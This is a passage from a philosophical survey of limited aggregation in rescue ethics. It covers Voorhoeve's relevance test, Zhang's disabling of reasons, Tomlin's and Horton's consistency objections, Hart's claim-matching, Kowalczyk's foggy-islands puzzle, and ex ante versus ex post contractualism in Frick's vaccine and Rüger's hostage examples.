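Voorhoeve warns that the sample isn't representative even of philosophers, because people interested in aggregation were more likely to take part. Still, the results show that the pattern isn't limited to the few people who have defended it in print. But almost a third of respondents rejected adding up even paraplegias, so the verdict on Life vs Paraplegias is less secure than the one on Life vs Headaches.

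### Whether we can trust the verdicts

A common worry is that we can't imagine huge numbers of headaches, so our intuitions about them are unreliable. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* develops this into a dilemma for any compromise between always adding and never adding. In the earlier example, a show starts a few minutes late for a googol viewers, and nobody's life is at stake. If the delay matters enormously, our intuition that it doesn't is badly mistaken, and we should also distrust our intuition that we should save one person's life rather than prevent the delay. If it matters very little, people's interests seem not to add up even when nothing more serious competes with them. We could say that how much the delay matters depends on the alternatives, but the paper calls this baffling. A leak under the sink matters more than a wobbly table, even if the leak is too expensive to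 fix.

Zhang can accept that the delay is enormously bad in total, since on his view totals don't settle whom we should rescue. This removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't show that our intuition about the rescue is reliable. Smaller numbers help here, because anyone can picture fifteen people who will each lose a finger, and most of us would still save one person's life instead. A critic can reply that this only shows that losing a finger is less than a fifteenth as bad as dying. As we add more people, the reply becomes harder to believe, but our intuition also becomes less certain.

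### Whether people could put their own claims first

Voorhoeve's explanation of relevance starts from two ways of treating people as equals. If everyone's well-being matters equally, satisfying ten equally strong claims seems ten times as important as satisfying one. But if we respect the separateness of persons, we should compare each person's claim with each competing claim, and the strongest should win. Voorhoeve thinks morality includes both ideas, and that we should therefore satisfy the greatest total of claims without departing too far from what we would do if we compared claims in pairs.

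To decide whether a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one, Voorhoeve imagines the person with the weaker claim choosing between that claim and a stranger's stronger one. This person cares about their own welfare as much as morality allows, and about the stranger's no more than it requires. The weaker claim is relevant if they could permissibly put it first, since we can then sympathise with their wish to press it; otherwise it is irrelevant.

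Suppose you can either prevent your own paraplegia or cure a stranger's fatal illness, and nobody else can help. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but you may help yourself instead. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death. It would be wrong to let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so a headache is irrelevant to death. Even from your own point of view, the stranger's claim should come first in that case.

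Taurek thought that because you may keep your arm rather than save a stranger's life, a rescuer may make the same choice for you. Voorhoeve concludes only that the rescuer should count your arm. Although one arm does not outweigh a life, enough arms may. This avoids the implausible part of Taurek's view and still explains why the permission to favour ourselves might matter to someone else.

On the invented scale, the 20% rule is equivalent to letting people give their own claims up to five times their normal weight. Someone about to lose a leg can then treat it as worth 150, more than a stranger's life at 100. Someone about to lose a finger can raise its weight only to 35. But if we took up everyone's point of view at once, as Nagel wanted, the life would outweigh the leg by 500 to 150. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* objects that legs would then never become relevant.

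This is a fair criticism if Voorhoeve is trying to follow Nagel. But someone who may favour their own leg over a stranger's life doesn't have to value that life as much as the stranger does. If they had to, they would not be permitted to favour their leg. Voorhoeve is asking what each person may do, so he has a reason to consider their points of view separately.

John Halstead objects that Voorhoeve has merely adjusted the two approaches until they give the verdicts he wants. Voorhoeve replies that we justify moral principles partly by how well they explain judgments we are confident about and partly by how well they fit with other principles and ideals. We have independent reason to believe in the permission to favour ourselves, so he isn't just inventing it to exclude headaches.

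The permission also handles some cases better than a fixed percentage does. In Parfit's Case Six, either Blue lives to 70 while everyone else dies at 30, or everyone lives to 35. Each of the others would gain five years, about 14% of the 35 that Blue could lose. If strength depended only on years gained, the 20% rule would require us to favour Blue even against a million people. Lowering the threshold to 10% would let these gains count, but not gains of only two years each, which are about 5% of the 38 years that Blue could then lose. It would be very hard to tell a million people that two more years of life count for nothing, but a threshold low enough to include those years would also include the finger.

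On Voorhoeve's test, those years probably do count, because you may surely keep two years of your own life rather than give a stranger many more. It is less clear that the test excludes the loss of a finger. Some people would say you must give up a finger to save a stranger's life, while others would call this heroic. If it is heroic, losing a finger is relevant to a death, and enough lost fingers can outweigh a death. So even people who accept the test can disagree about which claims to count.

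### The promised arms

Zhang argues that the test fails because what people may do for themselves can depend on things unrelated to how much they would lose. Suppose A has solemnly promised to save B's life if it is ever in danger, even if it means losing both arms. Now B is in danger, and *we* must choose between saving B's life and saving A's arms. Because of the promise, A may not put the arms first, so on Voorhoeve's test they are irrelevant. The test would require us to save B rather than the arms of everyone who had made the same promise, however many people that was. This is very hard to accept, because the promises don't make losing an arm any less terrible.

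Voorhoeve could reply that the test concerns what we owe to strangers, that A's promise means B is no longer a stranger in the relevant sense, and that we should therefore ask what A would have been permitted to do without the promise. This gives the right answer, but we need a rule for which facts to leave out. The obvious rule is to leave out anything that doesn't affect how much A and B stand to lose. If we follow it, the comparison of their losses seems to explain why A's arms count, and the permission only makes that comparison vivid.

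The same problem arises in the other direction. Suppose B has sincerely told A never to go to any trouble for B, even to save B's life. It might then be permissible for A to avoid a headache instead of saving B. But B hasn't released us, and A's headache shouldn't become a reason for us to let B die just because B released A.

Kamm also thinks we shouldn't explain relevance from the point of view of the person with the weaker claim. Hart (2022) says in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* that Kamm puts more emphasis on the person with the stronger claim, and on what would stand out to a disinterested third party. Her approach avoids the problem of the promised arms, since A's promise changes neither B's loss nor how A's injury looks to a bystander, but it gives us a less definite test.

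### How a life can disable a smaller reason

Zhang explains this by arguing that the value of someone's life can *disable* a headache as a reason. A disabled reason has no weight at all, unlike one that is merely outweighed. He compares this with learning that a room has blue lighting. Normally, if the walls look blue, you have a reason to believe they are blue. Once you know about the lighting, the way they look gives you no reason to believe this, not even a weak one.

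Zhang uses an example to show that the same thing happens with reasons for action. A stamp collector stands to inherit money from a healthy uncle and wants a rare stamp that costs $900. Hiding the uncle's asthma medicine would bring the inheritance sooner. Zhang thinks the stamp gives the collector no reason at all to hide it.

Mark Schroeder has argued that when we say there is no reason to do something, we may only be overlooking a very weak one. Zhang answers with another version of the case, in which the uncle and another relative both fall ill and the collector has enough medicine for only one. Even then, it would be objectionable to let the stamp collection count against the uncle, although a slight difference in the relatives' chances of survival could properly count. So the trouble with the stamp isn't just that it is a weak reason.

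This is a good reply to Schroeder, but the stamp would benefit the person making the decision. We may be offended because the collector would profit from the uncle's death. A stranger's sore throat is a better comparison with Life vs Headaches, and people disagree about whether curing it could break a tie between two lives. Some defenders of limited aggregation accept that it could.

Zhang connects disabling with respect by contrasting two mistakes about a Rembrandt. A parent who is struggling to support a family sells the painting to a buyer who will destroy it. If the painting was worth more than the money, the parent has misjudged how valuable it is. Someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table has also failed to understand what kind of value it has. Preventing headaches instead of saving a life would be the second kind of mistake. The person left to die could complain that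 we didn't respect their life, even if the headaches would have been worse in total.

The account easily handles the case of the promised arms, because A's promise changes neither the value of B's life nor the value of A's arms. It also explains why adding more headaches can't justify letting someone die. If each headache gives us no reason to do so, a million give us none either. Paraplegias do give us reasons, but this only makes it possible for them to outweigh a death. Zhang relies on the separate argument from equal consideration to explain why their number matters.

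Zhang credits Victor Tadros with a related account. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) describes Tadros as drawing the same distinction between outweighing a reason and disabling it. But according to Hart, Tadros treats the limits on what we may respectfully consider as "morally basic", one example of how the force of a consideration can depend on what else is at stake. Zhang tries to go further by deriving the limits from the nature of value. David Lefkowitz gives a slightly different explanation, on which a life at stake excludes the headaches from our consideration. On this view, the headaches may still be reasons, but we aren't to act on them.

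None of these accounts specifies exactly which claims a life disables. Zhang says that weighing a headache against a life would be inappropriate, but weighing paraplegia against one would not. If we aren't sure whether the loss of a finger counts, asking whether it would be inappropriate to count it doesn't help much. Voorhoeve's test is more useful, even if Zhang is right that it doesn't explain relevance. When nobody has made any promises, whether someone may refuse to bear a loss to save another person's life is good evidence of whether that loss is serious enough to count.

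Hart complicates the idea of being "relevant to a life". Suppose one ward has a dying patient and another has a hundred patients who will each lose a hand, and we send our resources to the first ward because lost hands aren't relevant to death. Then another dying patient arrives in the second ward, and we could save that patient as well as the hundred hands. Hart thinks we should now choose the second ward rather than toss a coin, although a sore throat shouldn't break such a tie. The hands couldn't break it either if a competing life simply stopped them from counting as reasons.

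Hart's solution is to distinguish relevance to someone's life from relevance to someone's chance of being saved. Patients about to lose a hand may not prioritize saving it over a stranger's life, but they may prioritize it over a stranger's equal chance of rescue. On the invented scale, suppose a hand is worth 15 and a 50% chance of living is worth 50. A claim must be worth at least 20 to be relevant to a life and at least 10 to be relevant to the chance, so the hand is relevant only to the chance. A sore throat is relevant to neither.

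### Vague thresholds and sliding weights

It is hard to believe that a claim starts to count at exactly 20%, or any other exact percentage, of the strongest competing claim. Voorhoeve's test doesn't provide a sharp line either, because there is no precise injury at which it becomes permissible to favour ourselves over a dying stranger. There may still be a difference between relevant and irrelevant claims, just as some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else.

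The more serious problem is how much depends on the line. On the invented scale, five claims with a strength of 20.1 outweigh a death, but no number of claims with a strength of 19.9 could. A tiny difference in the severity of an injury would determine whether we should spare five people from it or let a billion suffer it to prevent one death. Calling the line vague hides where this jump occurs but doesn't remove it.

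Alec Walen's *Risks and weak aggregation* (2020) is mainly about how to assess risks, but it also suggests a model of relevance that removes the jump. As Mann explains it, a claim's weight gradually declines as the strongest competing claim exceeds it by more, and reaches zero at the threshold. So a headache might count for something against the loss of a fingertip, less against the loss of a whole finger, and nothing against a death.

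There are many ways to draw the slope. Suppose a claim keeps its full weight when it equals the strongest competing claim and loses weight at a steady rate until it reaches 20%. A leg is 30% as strong as a life, an eighth of the way up from 20% to 100%, so it keeps an eighth of its strength, or 3.75. It then takes 27 legs to outweigh a death instead of four. The table shows how many claims of various strengths it would take:

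| Strength of each claim | Adding up everything | Aggregate Relevant Claims | Sliding weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 (a leg) | 4 | 4 | 27 |
| 21 | 5 | 5 | 381 |
| 20.1 | 5 | 5 | 3,981 |
| 19.9 | 6 | No number | No number |
| 7 (a finger) | 15 | No number | No number |

As claims get closer to the threshold, the number needed to outweigh a stronger claim grows without limit, so it is much less surprising that no number of claims below the threshold is enough. We still have to decide where the weight reaches zero, but a small mistake about this would rarely change what we should do. When the competing claim is to be saved from death, giving claims just above the threshold no weight instead of a tiny weight makes almost no difference unless thousands of people have them.

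We could try to avoid a threshold by letting a claim's weight shrink without ever reaching zero. For example, we could multiply each claim's strength by its ratio to the strongest competing claim. A finger would then keep 7% of its strength, or 0.49, and it would take 205 fingers to outweigh a death. This gives the same result as the strict version of Zhang's equal consideration, so enough headaches would again outweigh a death. Walen needs the weight to reach zero somewhere to keep the common verdict on Life vs Headaches.

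The drawback of sliding weights is that they make the strength of a competing claim matter even more. Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, a leg counts for 30 whenever it counts at all. On the steady slope, it counts for 3.75 against a death, 11.25 against a claim with a strength of 60, and 30 against another leg. Sliding weights also don't settle what to do when several options compete at once, and Mann thinks her arguments about such choices apply equally to Walen's model. Voorhoeve originally considered only cases in which the claims on each side are either all relevant or all irrelevant. Tomlin and Joe Horton have objected that views like these fail in more complicated choices.

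## Whether such limited adding up is consistent

Norcross's chain poses a challenge to limited aggregation. In the chain, enough slightly smaller harms always outweigh a larger one, from a death down to headaches. On the invented scale (death 100, leg 30, finger 7, with a threshold of 20%), two links are enough to produce a cycle. Four legs (120) outweigh a death, and eighteen fingers (126) outweigh four legs, since a finger is more than 20% of a leg. If "outweighs" were transitive, eighteen fingers would also outweigh a death. But a finger is only 7% of a death, too little to count against it, so the death outweighs the fingers and the three options form a cycle.

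Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A headache with a strength of 0.01 is much too weak to count against a death, but it counts against a claim five times as strong, which counts against one five times as strong again, and the sixth link reaches a death. A higher threshold only makes the chain longer. The chain would break only if the range of possible harms had a gap so wide that nothing below it was close enough to count against anything above it, and injuries seem to vary too gradually for that.

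Tomlin thinks such a cycle is much less troubling for Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve than for Temkin, since their views are about whom to help, not which outcomes are better. But suppose all three options are available at once, and we can save the dying person, the four legs or the eighteen fingers. Voorhoeve measures each claim against the strongest competing claim in any option, so on his view the fingers don't count and we should save the legs. If the dying person hadn't been in danger, we would have had to save the fingers. So the presence of someone we don't save changes which of the other two groups we help. Norcross, Parfit and John Halstead have all raised this kind of objection.

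Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that it would be disrespectful to let someone die to save other people's fingers, but not to save their legs. Tomlin finds these replies convincing, while Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve's fail. We can appeal to respect to explain to the dying person why we chose the legs. This appeal is less useful for explaining our choice to the eighteen people who lose their fingers, because we set their claims aside for someone who dies anyway.

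Voorhoeve's rule also ignores fingers when nobody could object to counting them. Suppose we can save one life, five people's legs, or five other people's legs along with a thousand fingers. Under the rule, we should save either group over the one life, yet the fingers still don't count because a life is at stake, so the second and third options tie. Mann avoids this by always judging relevance between two options at a time. The fingers then count when we compare the two groups with legs, and we should choose the third option, which beats both of the others. In a real cycle, no option beats all the others, and Mann thinks we then have to consider more than which option beats which.

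### Which claim sets the standard

In most of the cases philosophers use to support limited aggregation, everyone on the same side has the same amount at stake. Tomlin asks how to decide which claims are relevant when people on the same side have different amounts at stake.

Suppose we can save either ten fingers, with claims totalling 70, or two legs, with claims totalling 60. The fingers are strong enough to count against the legs, so the fingers' side wins. Now add a person with a claim of 100 to the fingers' side and a person with a claim of 90 to the legs' side. The fingers are too weak to count against a claim of 90, so the legs' side now wins by 150 to 100. It has gone from losing to winning even though we added a weaker claim to it than to the other side.

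Tomlin distinguishes two readings of Voorhoeve's phrase "the strongest competing claim". Anchor by Strength compares each claim with the strongest claim overall, while Anchor by Competition compares it with the strongest claim on the opposing side. The case of the ten fingers is a problem for both readings, and each also has problems of its own.

To test Anchor by Strength, Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew who can save either 22 fingers (154 on the invented scale) or five legs (150). An ethics adviser tells them by radio to save the fingers. They then learn that someone in the fingers group is dying. The dying person's claim makes the fingers irrelevant, so the legs now win by 150 to 100, and the adviser tells the crew to turn round. This breaks what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, that adding a claim to a group can't give us less reason to choose it. Voorhoeve and Kamm can't defend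 this result by appealing to respect, since sailing away from people because one of them is dying is hardly respectful.

Under Anchor by Competition, the fingers would still count, because they only compete with legs. But suppose we can save either one dying person (100) or four legs (120), so the legs win. We then add three people who will each lose a finger to the dying person's side, and a billion such people to the legs' side. The three fingers count because they compete with legs, but the billion fingers compete with a death, so they don't count. The dying person's side now wins by 121 to 120. This breaks the principle that we should give equal claims equal weight in deciding whom to save. The rule can even count a finger on one side while ignoring a more serious injury on the other.

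Tomlin considers two ways to treat equal claims equally without going back to a single standard:

- If any claim of a certain kind is irrelevant, all claims of that kind are. Suppose 23 fingers (161) beat five legs and one finger (157). If we add a dying person to the larger group of fingers, the single finger on the other side becomes irrelevant, and so do all the others. The legs' side then wins by 150 to 100.
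- If any claim is relevant, all claims at least as strong are too. Suppose one person is dying and sixteen others will each lose a finger. We should save the life. But if a seventeenth person who will lose a finger joins the dying person, that finger competes only with other fingers, so it counts, and then they all do. The sixteen fingers win by 112 to 107, and the person dies because of who they were with.

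Both rules break the Principle of Addition. Tomlin suspects the problem is general, because a single standard for all claims breaks this principle, and several standards allow us to treat equal claims unequally.

*Aggregation with Constraints* (Rüger 2020) points out that many attractive voting rules have a flaw similar to limited aggregation's violation of the Principle of Addition. Under these rules, a candidate can lose because one more supporter turns up to vote, which is known as the no-show paradox. We accept such rules partly because we need some way to combine people's preferences, but it is harder to believe that someone's need for rescue could be a reason to go elsewhere.

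### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argued in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that every version of limited aggregation faces a dilemma. Hart (2024), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, illustrates it with two hospital wards. The first ward has one dying patient, the second has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger, and we can treat only one ward. We should treat the first. Then a hundred patients who will each lose a leg arrive in the first ward, and five such patients arrive in the second.

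Some versions of limited aggregation deal with the strongest claim first. The five new legs in the second ward (150) outweigh the death (100), and the thousand fingers (7,000) then outweigh the hundred legs in the first ward (3,000). On these versions, we should therefore switch to the second ward, although the first was already favoured and gained twenty times as many new patients. This is the first horn of the dilemma. Hart shows that the same can happen even if the hundred new patients also have stronger claims than the five.

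If we stay with the first ward instead, we face the second horn of the dilemma. Suppose the patients had been in four separate wards, and we had compared the wards in pairs. We would have saved the five legs rather than prevent the death, and saved the thousand fingers rather than the hundred legs. Both groups we would have treated are now in the second ward, so treating the first ward reverses both choices.

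Hart's answer is that the first horn would be devastating but is avoidable, while the second is unavoidable but tolerable. The table shows why nobody who accepts limited aggregation can avoid the second horn:

| In the first ward | In the second ward | Which wins |
|---|---|---|
| One death | Five legs | Second |
| A hundred legs | A thousand fingers | Second |
| One death | A thousand fingers | First |
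| A hundred legs | Five legs | First |

The first two rows favour the second ward, and the last two favour the first ward, although both pairs of rows contain the same patients. Whichever ward we choose, we go against the result of one way of dividing the patients up. So we have to give up the principle that if A is preferable to B, and C to D, then A with C is preferable to B with D. Hart calls this principle Weak Additivity.

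This principle often fails outside ethics. A bookend is worth more with its pair, and a football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. Limited aggregation also gives reason to expect the principle to fail, since whether a finger counts depends on what else is at stake. Rüger makes a related point using a theorem of Broome's. If we can rank options consistently, and what happens to some people never affects how we should compare what happens to others, then we have to add up everyone's benefits. The theorem assumes transitivity, so it doesn't apply directly to limited aggregation, but it suggests that anyone who sometimes refuses to add has to let claims affect each other in this way.

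Horton thinks this leads to absurd results. Suppose that by pressing buttons we can save either the dying person or the five legs on our left, and either the hundred legs or the thousand fingers on our right. If our arms are too short to press two buttons at once, we should save the five legs and then the thousand fingers. But if our arms were slightly longer, we would face one combined choice and should save the dying person and the hundred legs. Hart replies that the length of our arms doesn't matter. If each choice leaves the other open, we should treat them separately, whether or not we press the buttons together. We should treat them as one choice only if saving the five legs means we can't save the hundred.

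This is a good reply, but it violates contraction consistency. If the buttons are independent, there are four combinations, and we should save the five legs and the thousand fingers. Now suppose the wiring changes so that our only options are to save those people or to save the dying person and the hundred legs. We should then save the dying person's group instead, even though the combination we had chosen is still available and we have lost only two combinations that we didn't want. The same failure makes the minimax complaint rule hard to justify to the person who loses out.

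### What the repaired versions give up

In a reply to Tomlin, Mann defends Anchor by Competition and argues that limited aggregation is logically sound. Her account of relevance as a relation between two options helps to explain how equal claims can have unequal effects. A person's claim to keep a finger can be a reason to choose the dying person's side over the legs' side, even if an equal claim is not a reason to make the reverse choice. This explains why three fingers might count when a billion don't, but it does little to make that result easier to accept.

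Other philosophers make relevance local. They match particular claims on one side with particular claims on the other, and ask only whether the matched claims are close enough in strength, not whether each claim counts in the choice as a whole. Victor Tadros developed one version, and van Gils and Tomlin, in *Relevance Rides Again?*, developed another called Sequential Claims-Matching. The lifeboat crew can then keep going, because the finger claims still count against the leg claims after the dying person arrives. But if we match the strongest claims first, we face the first horn of Horton's dilemma. The leg claims added to the first ward allow the finger claims to count against them, which helps to defeat the dying patient in that ward.

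Purely local relevance can also make a sore throat the tiebreaker between two lives, because if the lives match each other, only the sore throat is left. Some philosophers accept this, but a long series of matches can lead to the same result, with each claim balanced by slightly weaker ones until only something trivial remains.

Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, adds a veto to prevent this. We start with the strongest claims and balance them against relevant claims on the other side, and any claim left over decides the matter. But a person with a strong claim can veto any kind of claim that is irrelevant to theirs if counting it would mean they aren't saved. Steuwer's reason is that we owe a respectful justification to everyone we fail to save, and we can't give one to a dying person by pointing to fingers or sore throats. The dying patient in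 the first ward can therefore veto the thousand fingers, so we should treat the first ward.

The veto protects people from weaker claims on the other side, but doesn't stop weaker claims on their own side from helping them. This has a strange result, which Steuwer accepts. Suppose ten fingers (70) beat two legs (60), and we add a dying person to each side. The dying person on the legs' side can now veto the fingers, so the legs win, although we added the same claim to both sides. Steuwer says the new person changes what we can justify. That seems reasonable when the additions are equal, but the legs also win if the person added to their side has a claim of 90 and the person added to the fingers' side has a claim of 100, as in the original case of the ten fingers. Hart is therefore right that Steuwer's view faces a version of the first horn.

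Hart proposes matching claims with the closest relevant claims on the other side. In the two wards, this means matching claims to have a leg saved with each other. The five leg claims in the second ward then can't also count against the claim to be saved from death, so we should treat the first ward. Hart argues that this gives people better explanations, since it is better to tell someone that we couldn't save their leg because we were saving other people's legs than because we were saving fingers.

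The following table applies these methods to the two cases, using the invented scale. In both cases the first side was winning before we added anyone, and it gained more than the second, so it ought to win:

| Method | Ten fingers and a claim of 100, or two legs and a claim of 90 | A death and a hundred legs, or five legs and a thousand fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor by Competition (Mann) | Second side | First side |
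| Local relevance, strongest claims first | First side | Second side |
| Balancing with a veto (Steuwer) | Second side | First side |
| Matching the closest claims (Hart) | First side | First side |

Only Hart's method gets both cases right. Every version of limited aggregation requires giving up Weak Additivity, so this requirement isn't a reason to prefer another version to Hart's.

Philosophers are still proposing alternatives. Peter Graham's *Sequential Claims-Balancing* (2024) is another attempt to balance claims in sequence, and Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, defend a threshold-based version. Rüger's version, which is more modest than the usual ones, starts from the idea that a very strong individual claim can sometimes stand in the way of bringing about the best outcome. This fits well with Zhang's view that totals don't settle whom we should rescue.

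### Whether to give up the compromise

Bourguignon and colleagues, who are collecting papers for a special issue due after July 2027, list it as an open question whether partial aggregation is consistent or collapses into one of the extremes. Patrick Wu now thinks we have to choose an extreme. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) defended partial aggregation against another of Horton's arguments, about repeated decisions, by rejecting the principles of choice over time that the argument depends on. But Wu's more recent draft, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, uses the late show to argue against any compromise, then develops a theory that never adds up what matters for different people.

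The theory also holds that we can't justify an act to several people by appealing to the same person's interests each time, and that we should choose the option whose strongest remaining complaint is weakest. Suppose we can give Alice $1,000, or give Bob and Carol $900 each. If we help Alice, we can justify this to Bob by appealing to her interests, but we can't appeal to them again to answer Carol, who is left with a complaint worth $900. If we help Bob and Carol, we can justify this to Alice by appealing to Bob's interests, which leaves her with a complaint worth only about $100. So we should help Bob and Carol, although we would help Alice if only Carol were competing with her. The tiebreaker argument can't explain both verdicts, because Carol alone doesn't tie with Alice.

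This is an ingenious way to let a second person matter without adding anything up. Wu leaves the exact strength of complaints to intuition, but suppose we simply subtract the weaker claim from the stronger. Two claims of 51 then outweigh a claim of 100, since they leave a complaint of 49 instead of 51. But a billion claims of 49 don't, and no number of legs can outweigh a death. The theory also produces a cycle:

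- Two claims of 60 beat one claim of 100, because the largest remaining complaint is 40 instead of 60.
- Three claims of 35 beat two claims of 60, because the largest remaining complaint is 25 instead of 35.
- One claim of 100 beats three claims of 35, because the largest remaining complaint is 35 instead of 65.

So cycles aren't a good reason to give up limited aggregation for a theory of this kind. Someone who wants to avoid cycles would do better to add up everyone's claims.

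Pummer's book *The Rules of Rescue* tries to keep a compromise by combining partial aggregation of requiring reasons with permitting reasons that belong to individuals. Requiring reasons help to make an act required, while permitting reasons help to make it permissible without also helping to make it required, as the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. For example, the danger of a burning building may permit me to stay outside, but it doesn't require me to. *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025), a critical commentary co-written by Mann, welcomes the idea of individual permitting reasons but argues that Pummer needs to do more to make it plausible and to reconcile it with partial aggregation. Distinguishing the two kinds of reason also doesn't answer Tomlin's question, since we would still need to know which claim sets the standard for the requiring reasons.

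### Three islands in the fog

All the repaired versions are designed for mixed groups, but *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) needs only the original cycle. In its example, you are on a ship with some medicine that people on three islands urgently need. Without it, one person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Losing an arm is relevant to a death, and losing a finger is relevant to losing an arm, but losing a finger isn't relevant to a death.

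You are between two of the islands and can reach only one of them in time, but it is too foggy to tell which two they are. There are three equally likely possibilities:

| Closer island | More remote island | Whom limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| A: one death | B: a thousand arms | B |
| B: a thousand arms | C: a million fingers | C |
| C: a million fingers | A: one death | A |

The people on the more remote island will have a stressful wait, but this is a small harm compared with what they stand to lose. So limited aggregation favours the more remote island wherever you are, and it seems you should head there without waiting for the fog to clear.

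But every islander would prefer you to head for the closer island. Each island has a one in three chance of being the closer one and a one in three chance of being the more remote one. Everyone is therefore equally likely to be saved whichever you choose, and if you choose the closer island, they won't have to wait. Kowalczyk shows that a defender of limited aggregation has to reject one of three principles:

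- Statewise Dominance: if you should choose one act over another however the uncertainty turns out, you should choose it now.
- The Better-Prize Principle: other things being equal, a chance of a better outcome is better than the same chance of a worse one.
- Ex-Ante Pareto: you shouldn't choose an option that gives everyone affected worse prospects than another available option.

Older puzzles of this kind depend on people being willing to accept a small risk of a great harm in return for a good chance of avoiding a lesser one. This puzzle doesn't, because the chances are the same either way, and even someone who refused to take any risks would rather be rescued sooner. The puzzle also doesn't arise for people who always add up claims, or for those who always save the person with the most to lose. The first group would go to B, C and C in the three situations, and the second to A, B and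 A, so neither would always choose the more remote island. Wu's theory avoids the puzzle with these numbers, but not with the cycle of claims of 100, 60 and 35.

Kowalczyk thinks it would be much less plausible to reject the Better-Prize Principle than either of the others. If we reject Ex-Ante Pareto, we have to tell the islanders that we are following a policy they would all vote against. If we reject Statewise Dominance, we have to head for the closer island knowing that once the fog cleared, we would wish we had gone to the other one. We can't decide which principle to reject from limited aggregation alone, because the choice depends on whether we owe people a justification based on their chances or on what actually happens to them.

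## Risk and the choice between judging chances and judging outcomes

Suppose a policy will save one person we know by name from certain death, but will expose each of a million other people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. If we judge the policy ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, each of the million can object only to a tiny risk, which is trivial compared with what the person we can save would lose. If we judge it ex post, by what people actually suffer, the objection may be much stronger. Assuming the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that the policy will kill at least one of the million, and anyone it kills will lose as much as the person it saves would have lost.

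The individualist restriction doesn't determine which kind of complaint to consider, since both kinds belong to individuals. The choice matters for far more than a few unusual policies because, as the legal scholar Barbara Fried points out, hardly any act is certain to hurt anyone. Even if I point a gun at your head and pull the trigger, I may have forgotten to load it.

### Frick's vaccines

Scanlon originally judged principles ex post. Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), using an example that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, examines in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

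| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg permanently paralysed | None |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and an independent 0.1% chance of dying | About 1,000 |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive in full health, and 1,000 whom we can already identify die | 1,000 |

Ex ante, vaccine 2 is the best, because a 0.1% risk of death gives a child a weaker complaint than the certain loss of a leg. Vaccine 3 is the worst, because a thousand known children can complain that they are certain to die under it. Ex post, vaccine 1 is the best, because at least one child is virtually certain to die under either of the others, and vaccines 2 and 3 are about equally bad. Frick objects that the ex post ranking ignores the difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing of a particular person that they will die.

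Frick's main argument starts with a single child, Ann. In Rüger's version, full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to Ann and vaccine 2 9.99, so if she were our only patient, we should give her vaccine 2. Vaccine 2 remains better for each child as we add others in the same position, up to a million. Whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child given what anyone knew. Barnett's argument for sending the ship to the big island has the same structure.

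Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve reply that people's interests may agree only because nobody knows how each person will fare. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, gives an example with two boys who are going blind. One treatment would give each boy partial sight, worth 0.8. Another would give one boy full sight, worth 1, and the other much poorer sight, worth 0.65, with each boy having an equal chance of either. The second treatment is worth 0.825 to each boy ex ante. But a fully informed guardian of the boy who will do worse would object to it, and we already know that there is such a boy.

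This is a good reason not to treat the boys' agreement as decisive. But it doesn't settle which vaccine to use, because full information would also reveal about 999,000 children whose guardians would object to paralysing their legs. People's interests would conflict again, and vaccine 1 would win only if we resolved that conflict by the strongest complaint.

### Glass boxes

Rüger thinks the ex ante view allows the kind of trade that contractualists wanted to forbid. Suppose a villain has put twenty-six hostages in separate boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the others of extra-heavy glass. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, disfiguring the people inside. If we don't choose which, he will kill everyone. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will save her, because no single disfigurement is nearly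 as bad as her death.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows which hostage is in which box. Rüger assigns a disfigured hostage a well-being of 9.5 instead of 10. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. So on the ex ante view, we should let the person in the ordinary box die.

The number of hostages matters here exactly as it would if we added up their losses. Twenty disfigurements of half a unit each equal one death of ten units, so the ex ante view favours letting the one die once there are more than twenty others. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", because a larger group changes each person's chances. James (2012) describes the resulting dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. Contractualists who judge ex post find it hard to justify the risks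 of most public policy, but if they judge ex ante, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

A defender of the ex ante view can say that all twenty-six hostages would vote for the shot at the ordinary box. I think this is a serious justification that nobody could offer in Life vs Headaches. But it depends on ignorance that could end at any moment. Rüger imagines two vaccines, each certain to fail a different group of a thousand children whom we can't identify. We pick one at random, then learn the names of the children it will fail. On the ex ante view, those children now have a complaint against certain death, so we should switch to the other vaccine, even though just as many children will die. Rüger thinks switching would be arbitrary, and I find it hard to disagree.

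### Identified and statistical victims

Frick thinks we should sometimes give identified victims priority over statistical victims, who will die as a result of our choice but whom nobody can identify in advance. In his example, we can either rescue a miner trapped in a shaft or spend the money on making the mine safer for a hundred others, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average. But if only one other miner, Bob, would benefit, we should clearly rescue the trapped miner. None of the hundred has a stronger claim than Bob, so if we can't add their claims together, we should still rescue the trapped miner when all hundred would benefit.

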